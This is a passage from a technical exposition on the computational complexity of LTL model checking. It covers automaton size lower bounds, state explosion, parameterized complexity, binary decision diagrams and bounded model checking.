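F(B ∧ X³A ∧ ¬F(B ∧ X⁵A)).

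Each X in the original formula becomes 2n + 2 consecutive X's, and an added conjunct requires the word to consist of properly formed blocks. The new formula is longer than the original by only a polynomial factor.

Suppose a system M has two states, one where A is true and one where it is false, with transitions from each state to both. From the second position onward, its runs include every infinite sequence of truth values for A, so M has a run satisfying Xχ exactly when the one-proposition formula χ is satisfiable. Checking Xχ on M, whose size |M| is 6, is therefore PSPACE-hard, even though the formulas use only F, X and a single proposition.

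All of the hardness is now in the formula, so no improvement on the system side can help. But PSPACE-hardness does not prove that the time must be exponential in |φ|. That conclusion relies on the almost universal but unproved belief that some PSPACE problems have no polynomial-time algorithm.

### An automaton that cannot be small

An exponential lower bound on the size of the automaton, however, needs no unproved assumption. Katoen (2007), in *Complexity and Correctness of LTL Model Checking*, considers the property that the first n letters of a word are repeated in the next n. With one proposition p, each letter is 0 or 1, and the formula is the conjunction of Xⁱp ↔ Xⁿ⁺ⁱp for i from 0 to n − 1. Sharing the leading X operators among the conjuncts gives an equivalent formula φₙ with n² + 5n − 2 symbols, counting ↔ as one.

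Every Büchi automaton for φₙ has at least 2ⁿ states. For each block w of n letters, the automaton must accept the word ww000…. Let q(w) be the state that a chosen accepting run on this word reaches after the first w. If two different blocks w and v led to the same state, the automaton could read w and then continue as it does after reading the first v in vv000…. It would then accept wv000…, in which the first block is not repeated. The 2ⁿ blocks therefore lead to 2ⁿ different states.

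This argument applies to every possible translation. Its lower bound is nearly tight, since an automaton that records the first n letters and then checks them off one by one has fewer than 3 · 2ⁿ states.

The negation of φₙ needs a far smaller automaton. A word violates φₙ if a single letter in the first block differs from its counterpart in the second. A nondeterministic automaton can guess which letter that is, record whether it is 0 or 1, count n positions and compare the letter there with the recorded one. It needs n states to choose the position, 2n to count and one to accept.

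| n | Symbols in φₙ | States needed for φₙ | States sufficient for its negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 148 | at least 1,024 | 31 |
| 20 | 498 | at least 1,048,576 | 61 |

Model checking uses the automaton for the negated requirement. For n = 20, a tool needs only 61 states to check that every run begins with a repeated block, but over a million to check that no run does, because the second check needs an automaton for φₙ itself. The two requirements differ in length by one symbol, so |φ| does not predict the difference in automaton size.

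A system might not reach all of those states. Katoen notes that the model checker SPIN considers only automaton moves that match the system's current state. A system whose runs begin in only a few distinct ways would reach few of the million states, while the coin-tossing system would reach all of them.

### Requirements and assumptions

The repeated-block property is artificial, but much simpler formulas show the same contrast. According to *Minimal Büchi Automata for Certain Classes of LTL Formulas*, the smallest automaton for F p₁ ∧ … ∧ F pₙ has 2ⁿ states, because it must track which events have already happened. For n = 10, a formula of 29 symbols needs 1,024 states. The negation, that at least one of the events never happens, needs only n + 1 states, because the automaton can guess which event is missing and check only that one.

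A long list of requirements is therefore not a serious problem. M satisfies φ₁ ∧ φ₂ exactly when it satisfies both φ₁ and φ₂, so a tool can check the conjuncts separately, and the total time is the sum of the times for each check. Ten requirements whose negations have two-state automata take ten quick searches.

A long list of assumptions is worse because the assumptions cannot be checked separately. Engineers often want to know whether a system meets a guarantee g if its environment behaves well, which gives a formula of the form (a₁ ∧ … ∧ aₙ) → g. A violating run must satisfy the negation, a₁ ∧ … ∧ aₙ ∧ ¬g, so it has to satisfy every assumption at once. Combining ten two-state automata, one for each assumption, can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states before the guarantee is added.

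An engineer can leave out the assumptions that seem irrelevant to a given guarantee. This is safe if the check succeeds, since a guarantee that holds under some of the assumptions also holds under all of them. If the check fails, the counterexample may violate an omitted assumption, in which case the engineer has to put that assumption back and check again.

### Fairness conditions

Fairness conditions are the most familiar assumptions, and their effect on automaton size depends on their form. The condition GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₙ, which requires each of n events to happen infinitely often, looks much like F p₁ ∧ … ∧ F pₙ but avoids the exponential growth. An automaton can wait for p₁, then p₂, and so on, and start again after pₙ. It can safely miss events that happen out of turn because each event will happen again.

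Demri and Gastin (2012), in *Specification and Verification using Temporal Logics*, represent GF p ∧ GF q by an automaton with a single state and two acceptance sets, one for each event. Even for this formula, a careless translation creates unnecessary states. In LSV's example, the construction first produces four states, which a later step merges into one because they all have the same outgoing transitions.

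Strong fairness is harder to express. For each condition GF a → GF b, the straightforward automaton guesses whether a happens only finitely often or b happens infinitely often, so n conditions give 2ⁿ combinations of guesses. Emerson and Lei avoid this growth by leaving such conditions out of the formula and enforcing them during the search.

That reply applies only to tools with the feature and to assumptions that are fairness conditions. "The environment never withdraws a request before it is granted" is not a fairness condition, because a run can violate it in finitely many steps. An engineer can build such an assumption into the system description as an extra component that blocks the forbidden steps. This shortens the formula but can multiply the number of states of M.

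### Counting and chains of X

LTL has no numerals. The requirement that every request r gets an acknowledgement a within n steps has to spell out each step:

G(r → (a ∨ X(a ∨ X(a ∨ …)))).

Each additional step adds three symbols, so a limit of 1,000 clock cycles gives a formula of about 3,000 symbols. The bound of 2^O(|φ|) is impractically large for such a formula, but the automaton for its negation has only n + 2 states for a limit of n cycles. It nondeterministically chooses a request and counts n more steps without an acknowledgement. With 1,002 states, it can still make the product about a thousand times larger than the system. A counter variable in the system description would shorten the formula but could multiply the size of M by a similar factor.

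Exact delays can be a bigger problem. The formula G(in ↔ Xⁿ out) describes a delay line, whose output repeats its input n steps later. Checking this formula as a requirement takes only a small automaton, which can guess the one input that comes out wrong. But when the formula is an assumption about another component, the automaton must keep track of the last n inputs, so it needs at least 2ⁿ states, by the same argument as for repeated blocks.

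The size of the automaton can depend heavily on the translation, as the formula Xⁿp shows. It means that p holds n steps from now. Demri and Gastin use it to show the weakness of the general construction from consistent sets of subformulas. Each of p, Xp, X²p, …, Xⁿp can be true or false independently of the others, so there are 2ⁿ⁺¹ such sets. For n = 20 that is about two million, but 22 states are enough for an automaton to count to the right position and test p there.

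Demri and Gastin's own translation avoids the waste by recording only what the rest of the run still has to satisfy. It starts with the whole formula as its obligation. At each step it breaks the obligations down into conditions on the current letter and obligations for the next position. For X²⁰p, reading the first letter leaves X¹⁹p, reading the second leaves X¹⁸p, and so on. For G(p → F q), the resulting automaton has two states, one for when an F q obligation is outstanding and one for when none is.

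The translation also simplifies formulas first, for example by rewriting Gα ∧ Gβ as G(α ∧ β). Demri and Gastin say that small automata are possible in most practical cases, though the worst case remains exponential. They add that some constructions can take exponential time even when the final simplified automaton is small. The most efficient methods avoid this but are considerably more technical.

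The effort researchers have put into translating LTL formulas into small automata is evidence that the formula side adds to the work of model checking. *One Theorem to Rule Them All (2018)* calls it crucial that the automaton be as small as possible, since the size of the product is often the bottleneck in verification. It lists nine papers on such translations, published between 1999 and 2016. If the automaton multiplies a system of a hundred million states by ten instead of by two, the check may no longer fit in memory, even though both factors count as constants in the theory.

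### Why shallow nesting does not explain success

Demri and Schnoebelen wanted to turn the usual explanation for the success of LTL tools into a theorem. Part of that explanation concerns temporal height, the greatest number of temporal operators nested inside one another. For example, G(t1 → F c1) has height 2. They report that the height in practical applications is often at most 2, or 3 with fairness, even when a large specification combines many constraints. If small height made the problem easier, it could explain why the tools work.

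Limiting a formula's temporal height, meaning how deeply its temporal operators are nested, does not in general make model checking easier. With the operator U, model checking is still PSPACE-complete at height 2. The proof uses quantified Boolean formulas, such as "for every x there is a y such that (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y)". Deciding whether such a formula is true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

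Demri and Schnoebelen build a system whose runs choose a value for each variable in turn and then pick one literal from each clause, where a literal is a variable or its negation. The literal that a run picks is supposed to be true under the chosen values. After the last clause, the run returns to the choice point of some variable and chooses again from there. The LTL formula consists of conjuncts of two kinds:

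- For each variable x with "for every", G(s → ((¬e U x) ∧ (¬e U x̄))). Here s marks the state just before the choice of x, e marks a return to the choice just before it, and x and x̄ mark the choices "true" and "false". A run must try both values of x before it revises the earlier choice.
- For each literal in a clause, a conjunct such as G(x̄ → (G¬l ∨ (¬l U d))), where l marks the picking of the literal x and d marks the choice point for x. After making x false, a run may not pick x as a true literal until it has gone back to choose x again.

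Some run satisfies all of these conjuncts exactly when the quantified formula is true. Each conjunct has at most 12 symbols and a height of at most 2, and any one of them could appear in an ordinary specification. The hardness comes from requiring a single run to satisfy all of them.

If formulas use only F and X, bounding their height helps a little, because model checking at any fixed height is then in NP. But it is NP-complete from height 1 upward, and Demri and Schnoebelen point out that NP-hard problems are already intractable. Schmitz shows that simple formulas are enough for NP-hardness, using a similar system in which each run chooses a value for every variable. A clause such as x ∨ ¬y ∨ z becomes F x ∨ F ȳ ∨ F z, and a conjunction of such clauses encodes Boolean satisfiability without nesting any temporal operators.

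Demri and Schnoebelen concluded that their results do not formally justify the supposed simplicity of practical applications, and that several natural explanations are "not sufficient". They suggested studying restrictions on the models, average cases, or separate measures for models and formulas instead. Their theorems concern the worst formulas of a given shape, and engineers do not normally write specifications that encode quantified Boolean formulas. The results therefore do not explain the practical success of LTL tools, but they do not cast doubt on it either. They do show that even with short conjuncts and shallow nesting, a check can require a lot of computation when a violating run must meet many conditions at once, as when a requirement has a long list of assumptions.

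## The view that the model hides the larger exponential

In both Lichtenstein and Pnueli's linear bound and the hardness results for long formulas, the input M is written out state by state. But tools generate M from a description D, and M is usually exponentially larger than D, so an algorithm linear in |M| can take time exponential in |D|.

Demri, Laroussinie and Schnoebelen (2005) state the objection in terms of components in *A Parametric Analysis of the State-Explosion Problem in Model Checking*. If k components have total size n, the system they form can have on the order of nᵏ states, which is exponential in n when k can grow. Demri et al. agree that formulas are small in practice and state graphs are huge, and for this reason they locate the main obstacle to model checking in how M is built.

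Both points appear in the *Turing Lecture* by Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis, three founders of the field who shared the 2007 award and each wrote a part. Emerson's part repeats Lichtenstein and Pnueli's defence of LTL, and Clarke's part calls state explosion "the major problem in model checking".

### How fast the states multiply

The growth can be calculated exactly for the lock. Suppose k processes share it. While the lock is free, every process is idle or trying, which gives 2ᵏ states. While it is taken, one of the k processes is critical and each of the others is idle or trying, which gives another k · 2ᵏ⁻¹ states. All of these states are reachable, so M has (k + 2) · 2ᵏ⁻¹ states. A similar count gives k(k + 5) · 2ᵏ⁻² transitions. The last column of the table assumes a search that visits a billion states a second.

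| Processes | States | Transitions | Time to visit every state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 14 | 8 nanoseconds |
| 10 | 6,144 | 38,400 | 6 microseconds |
| 30 | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ | 2.8 × 10¹¹ | 17 seconds |
| 100 | 6 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³³ | 2 × 10¹⁵ years |

Each new process slightly more than doubles the number of states, so a computer a thousand times faster could handle only 39 processes in the 17 seconds needed for 30. Memory is a tighter limit than time, since a record of the visited states for 30 processes takes about 137 gigabytes at eight bytes per state. Emerson considers a search that stores states one by one adequate for systems of about a million states, or 16 processes for the lock.

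The formula adds nothing to this growth. The violation of G(t1 → F c1) has two temporal operators however many processes there are, so its factor in the time bound stays at 16.

Data can cause the same explosion without any concurrency. Clarke's example is a counter with n bits, which has 2ⁿ states. At a billion states per second, the search would need about 585 years to follow a 64-bit counter through one full cycle. A search running at that rate since the Big Bang would have visited about 4 × 10²⁶ states, which is roughly the number of combinations of 88 Boolean variables, or 11 bytes of data.

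The length of D depends on what one counts. The number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length, in digits, of the numeral that sets the number of processes in the Promela program. Complexity results usually avoid this by counting every component separately, so that |D| grows in proportion to the number of processes and M grows as a single exponential.

### Hardness with a three-symbol formula

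A system with many states is not necessarily hard to check, since a cleverer algorithm might not need to visit them. The proof that no such algorithm is likely to work for every description uses Turing machines, as the earlier proof of PSPACE-hardness did. That proof put the machine's rules in the formula. Putting them in the description instead shortens the formula to G¬accept.

The example again uses a Turing machine that solves an arbitrary PSPACE problem on N cells of tape. For each cell, D has enough Boolean variables to record the cell's content, including the machine's internal state when the head is there. If the machine has two symbols and seven internal states, each cell has 2 + 2 × 7 = 16 possible contents, so four variables per cell are enough. Another variable, accept, becomes true when the machine accepts. The initial values of the variables encode the machine's input.

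The rules become conditional assignments. For cells 2 and 3, the earlier proof's example rule becomes the line

if cell 2 holds b with the head on it in state q, then write c in cell 2 and put the head on cell 3 in state r.

D has one such line for every rule and every cell, so the number of lines grows in proportion to N. D needs no long chains of X like those in the earlier formula, because a variable keeps its value until a line changes it. If no line applies, the system repeats its last state forever.

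Each reachable state of M is a configuration of the machine, and each run of M is one of the machine's computations. M satisfies G¬accept exactly when the machine does not accept. A polynomial-time method for checking this one formula on every description would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE in polynomial time.

The machine can be deterministic, in which case M has a single run. With 100 cells, two symbols and seven internal states, that run could pass through as many as 10³³ configurations. So a short description of one long computation is enough for the hardness, without concurrency or nondeterminism.

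In *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Branching-Time Model Checking* (1999), Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper prove the same for concurrent programs, with one process per tape cell instead of the variables. When the head moves, the process it leaves and the process it enters take a step together. Their property is EF accept, the negation of G¬accept. It holds when some run reaches acceptance. They trace the lower bound to a 1977 result by Dexter Kozen.

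### What changes when the input is a description

For LTL as a whole, the complexity class does not change. The memory-saving search of the last section keeps only a few atoms at a time and needs memory polynomial in |φ| + log |M|. If |M| is at most exponential in |D|, log |M| is at most polynomial in |D|. The search can use D to check whether one state can follow another, so it never needs M as a list. A state of the lock with 100 processes fits in 201 bits, two for each process and one for the lock, although no computer could store all the states.

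In *Complexity Results for Model Checking*, Cheng (1995) proves that LTL model checking stays in PSPACE for every kind of description whose state space is at most exponentially larger than the text. Cheng calls these "compact systems" and requires only that a Turing machine with polynomial memory can simulate them step by step. Synchronized automata are one example. Another is the Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places. A net with n places and at most K tokens in each has at most (K + 1)ⁿ states, so 20 places with up to nine tokens each allow up to 10²⁰ states.

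The classes do change when the formula is fixed, and also for CTL. In the table, NLOGSPACE is the class of problems, such as finding a path in a directed graph, that a nondeterministic program can solve with memory logarithmic in the size of the input.

| Problem | Input is M, written out | Input is D |
|---|---|---|
| LTL, formula can grow | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| LTL, formula fixed | NLOGSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
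| CTL, formula can grow | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| CTL, formula fixed | NLOGSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

The entries for D follow from the size of M, which can be exponential in |D|. An algorithm that needs memory logarithmic in |M| needs memory polynomial in |D|, and one that needs time polynomial in |M| may need time exponential in |D|. For CTL, the standard method of labelling every state would also take exponential memory. Kupferman and colleagues avoid this by exploring M from the initial state and recomputing labels instead of storing them, so their method needs memory polynomial in the size of the program.

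The results in the right-hand column weaken the old complexity argument for branching time. When the input is a description of the system, CTL and LTL model checking are both PSPACE-complete, even for a fixed formula. Sistla and Clarke's separation of the two logics is correct, but it applies to systems already expanded into lists of states. Vardi and Wolper presented their automata method in 1986 as a way to verify concurrent programs, so the usual input was a description from early on.

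The alternation-free µ-calculus, which extends CTL, defines properties by applying a one-step rule repeatedly until nothing changes. Checking a fixed formula takes polynomial time in |M|, but Kupferman and colleagues prove that it is EXPTIME-complete for concurrent programs. EXPTIME-complete problems provably need exponential time, whereas the corresponding claim for LTL rests on the unproved belief that P differs from PSPACE.

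### The longer text dominates

The time bound for LTL can now be written with both texts as inputs. M has size at most 2^O(|D|) if every bit of the system's state appears in D, and the formula multiplies the work by 2^O(|φ|). The total is

2^O(|D|) · 2^O(|φ|) = 2^O(|D| + |φ|).

The two lengths affect this bound in the same way. Lichtenstein and Pnueli's version looks asymmetric because |M| is already exponential in one of them.

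The formula and the system's description can each make checking PSPACE-hard while the other stays fixed. The last section showed this for a growing formula and a fixed system with two states. The Turing machine construction above shows it for a growing description and a fixed formula with three symbols.

Which exponential matters more depends on the lengths of the formula and the system description, and the description is usually far longer. For example, a circuit with 200 one-bit registers has up to 2²⁰⁰ states. If the requirement has five temporal operators, each state has up to 2⁵ atoms, so the atom graph has up to 2²⁰⁵ nodes. Doubling the number of temporal operators raises this bound to 2²¹⁰, while doubling the number of registers raises it to 2⁴⁰⁵. Lichtenstein and Pnueli held that the exponential in |φ| can be disregarded because formulas are short. By the same reasoning, the exponential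 in |D| is a concern because descriptions are long.

The length of D is only a rough guide to the number of states, however, because a short program with a large array may have far more states than a long program with few variables. The exponent depends on the number of bits needed to record a state.

The exponential also appears in algorithms for software. Boolean programs are simplified programs whose variables can only be true or false, and several tools check them in place of the original code. According to *Analysis of Boolean Programs*, all the earlier algorithms it reviews take time at least exponential in the size of the program.

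### Few components

PSPACE-hardness does not rule out an algorithm that is exponential only in the number of components, just as Lichtenstein and Pnueli's is exponential only in the length of the formula. Such an algorithm could be practical for systems with few components. Demri and colleagues examined this possibility, taking the number of components, k, as a parameter alongside |φ|.

Building the full product of k components with n states each takes time on the order of nᵏ. Ten components with 100 states each have 10²⁰ combinations. A fixed-parameter algorithm would have to remove k from the exponent of n. For example, a running time of 2ᵏ · n², with n now the 1,000 states of all ten components together, would mean about a billion steps. Such algorithms exist for some hard problems, such as finding k nodes of a graph that touch every edge. For others, such as finding k nodes that are all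 joined to each other, no one knows how to remove k from the exponent.

Model checking is of the second kind. Demri and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to deciding whether a nondeterministic Turing machine can accept using at most k cells of tape. The number of cells is small, but the alphabet may be as large as the input allows. For example, a machine with five cells and a thousand symbols has 10¹⁵ possible tapes.

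To simulate such a machine, Demri and colleagues use one component for each cell, one for the internal state and one for the position of the head. These k + 2 components have a total size on the order of k · n², where n is the size of the machine. In the other direction, a Turing machine can simulate k components by storing each component's current state in a separate cell.

The equivalence places the problem high in a hierarchy of classes that complexity theorists believe lie beyond fixed-parameter tractability, so an algorithm with running time f(k) · nᶜ is very unlikely. Demri and colleagues say "very probably" because proving that no such algorithm exists would also prove that P differs from PSPACE. If P equalled PSPACE, the problem would be solvable in polynomial time and therefore fixed-parameter tractable for any parameter.

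The result still holds when only two components move at a time and the rest wait, when components communicate with just two signals, and when every component is deterministic. The problem also remains hard when the formula may use only X, ∨ and a single proposition, as in p ∨ Xp ∨ XXp, which a run satisfies if it reaches p within two steps. With formulas this simple, the problem is still as hard as deciding whether a nondeterministic Turing machine accepts within k steps, another problem for which researchers expect no fixed-parameter algorithm.

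In their proof, Demri and colleagues turn the formula into a Büchi automaton with 2^O(|φ|) states and add it to the system as one more component. Fixed-parameter tractability allows this exponential because |φ| is a parameter. The remaining problem is to find a repeating state in a product of k + 1 components, which is equivalent, in the fixed-parameter sense, to asking whether the product can reach a given state. Fairness conditions that require certain sets of states to recur need only one more component, which checks for each set in turn. LTL model checking is therefore no harder than reachability when k and |φ| are parameters.

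The theorem concerns a few large components, whereas the lock has many components of three states each. The lock has at most 2 · 3ᵏ combinations, a bound that depends only on k, so checking a fixed requirement on it is trivially fixed-parameter tractable in k. This doesn't help when k is 100. Limiting either the number of components or their size helps only if the other is also small.

### Short formulas and symbolic models

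de Haan and Szeider (2016), in *Parameterized Complexity Results for Symbolic Model Checking of Temporal Logics*, object that even a list of components is often impractical to write out. They describe the whole system by a propositional formula over two copies of its variables, one for the present state and one for the next. A two-bit counter, with x₁ as the low bit, is

(x₁′ ↔ ¬x₁) ∧ (x₂′ ↔ (x₁ ↔ ¬x₂)).

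In a two-bit counter, the low bit changes at every step, and the high bit changes when the low bit is 1. Each added bit doubles the number of states, while the length of the formula grows polynomially with the number of bits.

With |φ| as the parameter, LTL model checking is fixed-parameter tractable when M is written out, but not when the model is symbolic. Checking the single formula Gp on a symbolic model is already PSPACE-hard, so the problem remains hard even when |φ| is constant. Short formulas, which Lichtenstein and Pnueli pointed to, are therefore not enough to make checking efficient in terms of D without some further restriction on the system.

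de Haan and Szeider then looked for such a restriction. In the hard case for Gp, M has a single path through exponentially many different states. This suggests limiting the longest loop-free path, meaning the longest path that visits no state twice. They require its length to be at most polynomial in the size of the description, and they ask whether a program can then translate the problem efficiently into SAT, the question of whether a propositional formula can be made true. SAT is NP-complete, but the programs that solve it are often fast in practice.

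The restriction does not make checking easy, even when no loop-free path has more than two steps. Suppose the first step from the initial state chooses truth values for n variables, so that there are 2ⁿ possible paths. A second step leads to a marked state if those values satisfy a given propositional formula ψ. The property "the system never reaches a marked state" is then true exactly when ψ is unsatisfiable.

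A translation into SAT does exist for formulas whose only temporal operators are F and G. Kroening and colleagues showed in 2011 that if any run violates such a formula, then some violating run consists of a lead-in and a loop whose combined length is at most proportional to the longest loop-free path. A SAT solver can look for a run within that bound. The constant of proportionality depends on the formula and may be exponential in |φ|, which is acceptable here because |φ| is the parameter.

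Allowing X or U makes the problem PSPACE-hard again, still with a formula of constant size. The proof arranges the states in a binary tree with n levels of choices, where each level sets one variable of a quantified Boolean formula. A run can move down the tree and back up. The longest loop-free path climbs from one leaf to the root and descends to another, which takes 2n steps. But a fixed LTL formula can force a run to traverse the tree, trying both values of each "for every" variable and one value of each "there is" variable. With 40 variables, half of them "for every", the run has to visit about a million leaves, although no loop-free path has more than 80 steps.

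Both requirements of the lock and its strong fairness condition use only F and G, so they belong to the favourable case. The lock itself does not satisfy the restriction on paths. One process at a time can join or leave the set of trying processes, and it leaves by taking the lock and releasing it. An order known as a Gray code goes through all 2ᵏ sets in this way without repeating one. For two processes it gives the path ii, ti, tt, ct, it, and for 30 it gives a loop-free path of more than a billion steps.

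A violation may still be easy to find. The run that starves process 1 in the two-process lock also exists in the 30-process lock if the other 28 processes stay idle, and it has a lead-in of one state and a loop of three. The long path matters when the requirement holds, because a search limited to short runs cannot by itself rule out a violation in a longer run.

### Worst cases and engineered systems

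Defenders of model checking reply that engineers do not write descriptions like the ones in these proofs. Clarke concedes in the lecture that state explosion is unavoidable in the worst case if P differs from PSPACE, but reports steady progress over 28 years on "special types of systems that occur frequently in practice". Emerson adds that people will prefer an algorithm that repeatedly performs well to one with a better theoretical bound but worse observed performance.

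The lock example supports the reply. With 100 processes it has 6 × 10³¹ states, but a few sentences prove mutual exclusion for any number of processes. A process can take the lock only when the lock is free, and only the critical process can release it, so while one process is critical, no other can become critical. This proof uses the structure of D without listing the states of M, and some tools exploit such structure automatically. For the Turing machine's description, by contrast, the only general way to learn whether accept ever becomes true may be to follow the computation.

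Some engineered systems come close to the hard case. A processor with its memory is a machine with a bounded tape, and deciding whether a program on it ever reaches an error is the problem used in the hardness proof. Under the usual assumptions, the theorems rule out an efficient method that works for every description, but they don't show how many of the descriptions that engineers write are hard.

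The same reply can be made about the formulas in the last section's hardness proofs. It would be inconsistent to dismiss the exponential in |φ| because practical formulas don't reach the worst case, but still assume the worst case for the exponential in |D|.

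## The view that counting states is the wrong measure

Critics of counting states argue that many systems are like the 100-process lock, which has far too many states to list but a short proof of mutual exclusion. In *Symbolic Model Checking* (1992), Burch, Clarke and colleagues argued that systems with many components often have a regular structure that a table of states cannot exploit.

Several methods avoid listing states one by one. The cost of each depends on a different quantity, and for the 100-process lock these quantities are small:

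| Method | What governs the cost | Value for the lock with 100 processes |
|---|---|---|
| State-by-state search | Reachable states | 6 × 10³¹ |
| Binary decision diagrams | Nodes in the diagram | 301 for the set of reachable states |
| Bounded model checking | Steps to the nearest violation | 5 for the run that starves process 1 |
| Inductive invariants | Conditions added to the requirement | 100 for mutual exclusion |
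| Partial-order reduction | Orders of steps with different results | 1 for the first 100 requests, out of about 10¹⁵⁸ |
| Abstraction | States of the simplified system | 12 for mutual exclusion between two processes |

None of these methods escapes the PSPACE-hardness of checking descriptions, so under the usual assumptions each of them is slow on some systems.

### Binary decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram (BDD) represents a set of states as a graph. Each node tests one Boolean variable and has one outgoing edge for each value. Every path tests the variables in the same order and ends at 1 if the state is in the set and at 0 otherwise. The tool merges identical parts of the graph, so each set has exactly one BDD for a given order of variables.

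The variable order can greatly affect a BDD's size. Burch and colleagues use the formula (a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ d) as an example. In the order a, b, c, d, its BDD has four nodes. In the order a, c, b, d, it has six, because the graph needs separate paths for the two values of a while c is tested. For 20 such pairs, the good order needs 40 nodes and the bad one more than two million.

Suppose the BDD for the lock tests the lock variable first and then two bits for each process, "critical" and "trying". If the lock is free, no process may be critical, and one node per process checks this. If the lock is taken, exactly one process must be critical, which needs two more nodes per process. After the critical process, the BDD reuses the nodes from the first case, since no later process may be critical. The BDD for k processes therefore has 3k + 1 nodes, so each new process adds only three nodes, although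 it more than doubles the number of states.

The tool finds this set by breadth-first search. It starts with the initial state, repeatedly adds all successors of the current set at once, and stops when the set no longer grows. In the 100-process lock, the farthest state has one process critical and 99 trying, and it is 101 steps from the initial state. The BDDs for the intermediate sets are larger than the final one, because a BDD for "reachable within j steps" must encode the number of trying processes. They have on the order of k² nodes, which is still only thousands.

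Burch and colleagues tested the method on a processor pipeline that reads two operands from a file of four registers, combines them and writes the result back. With 12-bit registers, the pipeline has about 1.5 × 10²⁹ reachable states. Checking an 8-bit version that computes only exclusive-or took about 22 minutes on a Sun 3/60 workstation. The BDD for its transition relation, the set of all possible steps, had 42,000 nodes.

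The number of BDD nodes grew only linearly with the width of the registers, because Burch and colleagues grouped the variables by bit position and only the control bits and the carry bit pass from one position to the next. A multiplier passes much more information between positions, and they warn that its BDD "would quickly become unmanageable". The size of a BDD thus depends on how much information about the earlier variables it must encode at each point in the variable order. They describe the method as a heuristic that leaves the worst case unchanged.

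The search can also take too many rounds. An n-bit counter that starts at 0 reaches all 2ⁿ states, and the BDD for that set is the leaf 1. But the search adds only one state per round, so it needs about 2ⁿ rounds. Burch and colleagues reduce this to about n rounds with iterative squaring, which computes the pairs of states at most 2, 4, 8, … steps apart. However, they found that the BDDs for these pairs are often impractically large.

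### The formula as extra state variables

In a state-by-state search, the automaton for the negated formula multiplies the number of states. A symbolic tool instead adds the automaton to the model's description. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) treats the automaton as a circuit whose single register holds its current state. An automaton with 2ᵐ states needs an m-bit register.

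When states are encoded in bits, the exponential growth in |φ| adds only a few variables. A circuit with 200 one-bit registers and a formula with five temporal operators give a system of about 205 bits. Even the repeated-block formula for n = 20, whose automaton has over a million states, adds only 26 bits, of which 20 store the first block and six count positions.

The BDDs may still be exponentially large. If the system keeps its own copy of the block, the tool has to represent the condition that the two copies agree. That takes few nodes if the variable order pairs each stored bit with its counterpart, but more than a million if one whole copy comes before the other. The system's own variables cause the same difficulty, so a symbolic tool treats both sources of exponential growth alike.

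To find violating runs, the tool starts with all states of the product and repeatedly deletes those that cannot reach an accepting state still in the set. The remaining states are exactly those that begin a violating run. This takes one search inside another, and Burch and colleagues note that the number of rounds may reach the square of the greatest distance between states.

### A limit on every compact representation

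Engineers had long observed that BDDs sometimes explode in size, but it was unclear whether a better data structure could prevent this. Ferrara, Liberatore and Schaerf prove in *The size of BDDs and other data structures* that no data structure can prevent it in every case.

Ferrara and colleagues show that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no data structure for the set of initial states from which some run satisfies a formula can always have size polynomial in the model and the formula and also allow a state to be looked up in polynomial time. This holds even if a tool has unlimited time to build the structure. The polynomial hierarchy is a series of ever larger complexity classes that begins with P and NP and lies inside PSPACE. Most complexity theorists believe that its levels are all different, which would mean that it does not collapse.

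The proof encodes a planning problem in the choice of initial state. Planning is the problem of deciding whether some sequence of actions makes a goal true, and it is PSPACE-hard even if each action has at most two preconditions and two effects. With n facts there are only on the order of n⁴ such actions, so one model of polynomial size can contain them all. Each action has an extra bit that switches it on. No action changes these bits, so the initial state determines which actions are available.

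The initial state then determines which actions are available, and a single model contains every planning problem with n facts. Once built, a small table of answers with fast look-up would solve all of these problems quickly. The formula is used only to check whether a run can reach a state where p holds, so its length does not affect the result.

The theorem covers BDDs in every variable order, all their known extensions, and newer representations. *Symbolic Model Checking using Intervals of Vectors* (Morard and Buchs, 2026), for example, describes a structure that stores sets of Petri-net states by lower and upper bounds, so that one pair of bounds can represent infinitely many states. Such a structure can make more systems easy to check, but the structure cannot be small for every system.

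The theorem applies only to algorithms that compute the whole set of answers, as Ferrara, Liberatore and Schaerf (2010) note in *On the size of data structures used in symbolic model checking*, an earlier report on this work. It therefore does not cover bounded model checking or state-by-state search.

"Regular structure" is also hard to define. One candidate is treewidth, which measures how far the links between variables are from forming a tree. A formula with small treewidth has a BDD of polynomial size, but model checking has to chain copies of the transition relation and hide intermediate variables. Ferrara and colleagues cite an earlier result that these operations destroy the good properties of small treewidth, so a model whose description has small treewidth is not guaranteed to be easy to check.

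### Bounded model checking

Bounded model checking, which dates from 1999, looks only for violations of limited length. Heljanko and Niemelä, in *Bounded LTL Model Checking with Stable Models*, explain that typical SAT solvers need only a polynomial amount of memory, which avoids the space problem of BDDs. The tool makes one copy of the state variables for each position from 0 to n and writes the formula

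Init(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₙ₋₁, sₙ) ∧ Violation(s₀, …, sₙ),

where Init describes the initial states and T the possible steps. A SAT solver then looks for values that make it true. For a liveness requirement, Violation requires the last state to equal an earlier one, with an accepting state of the automaton somewhere in the loop between them.

The starving run of the lock appears at n = 5. The product starts at (ii, W), moves to (ti, W) and then (tt, N), and returns to (tt, N) three steps later. With 100 processes, the other 98 can stay idle, so the bound is still 5. Each position needs 202 bits, 201 for the lock and one for the automaton, so the six positions need 1,212 variables, which is a small problem for a SAT solver.

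If the solver finds nothing, a longer violation may still exist. Heljanko and Niemelä report that finding the exact bound that would rule this out is often infeasible. Bounds that are easy to obtain are too large, and for the Petri nets they study, such bounds are exponential in the number of places. For mutual exclusion on the lock, 101 steps would be enough for 100 processes, but a tool that used the longest loop-free path as its bound would need more than a billion steps for 30 processes. Heljanko and Niemelä conclude that the method works best for "bug hunting".

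A bug can also be too deep to find. If a 64-bit counter triggers an error only at its highest value, the shortest violation has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ steps, and no solver could handle a formula encoding that many steps.

Modelling concurrency by interleaving can make violations longer than necessary, because 100 processes need 100 steps to request the lock. Heljanko and Niemelä let independent actions happen in a single step, so all 100 requests take one step. They leave out the operator X because steps no longer correspond to single actions.

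### Turning liveness into safety

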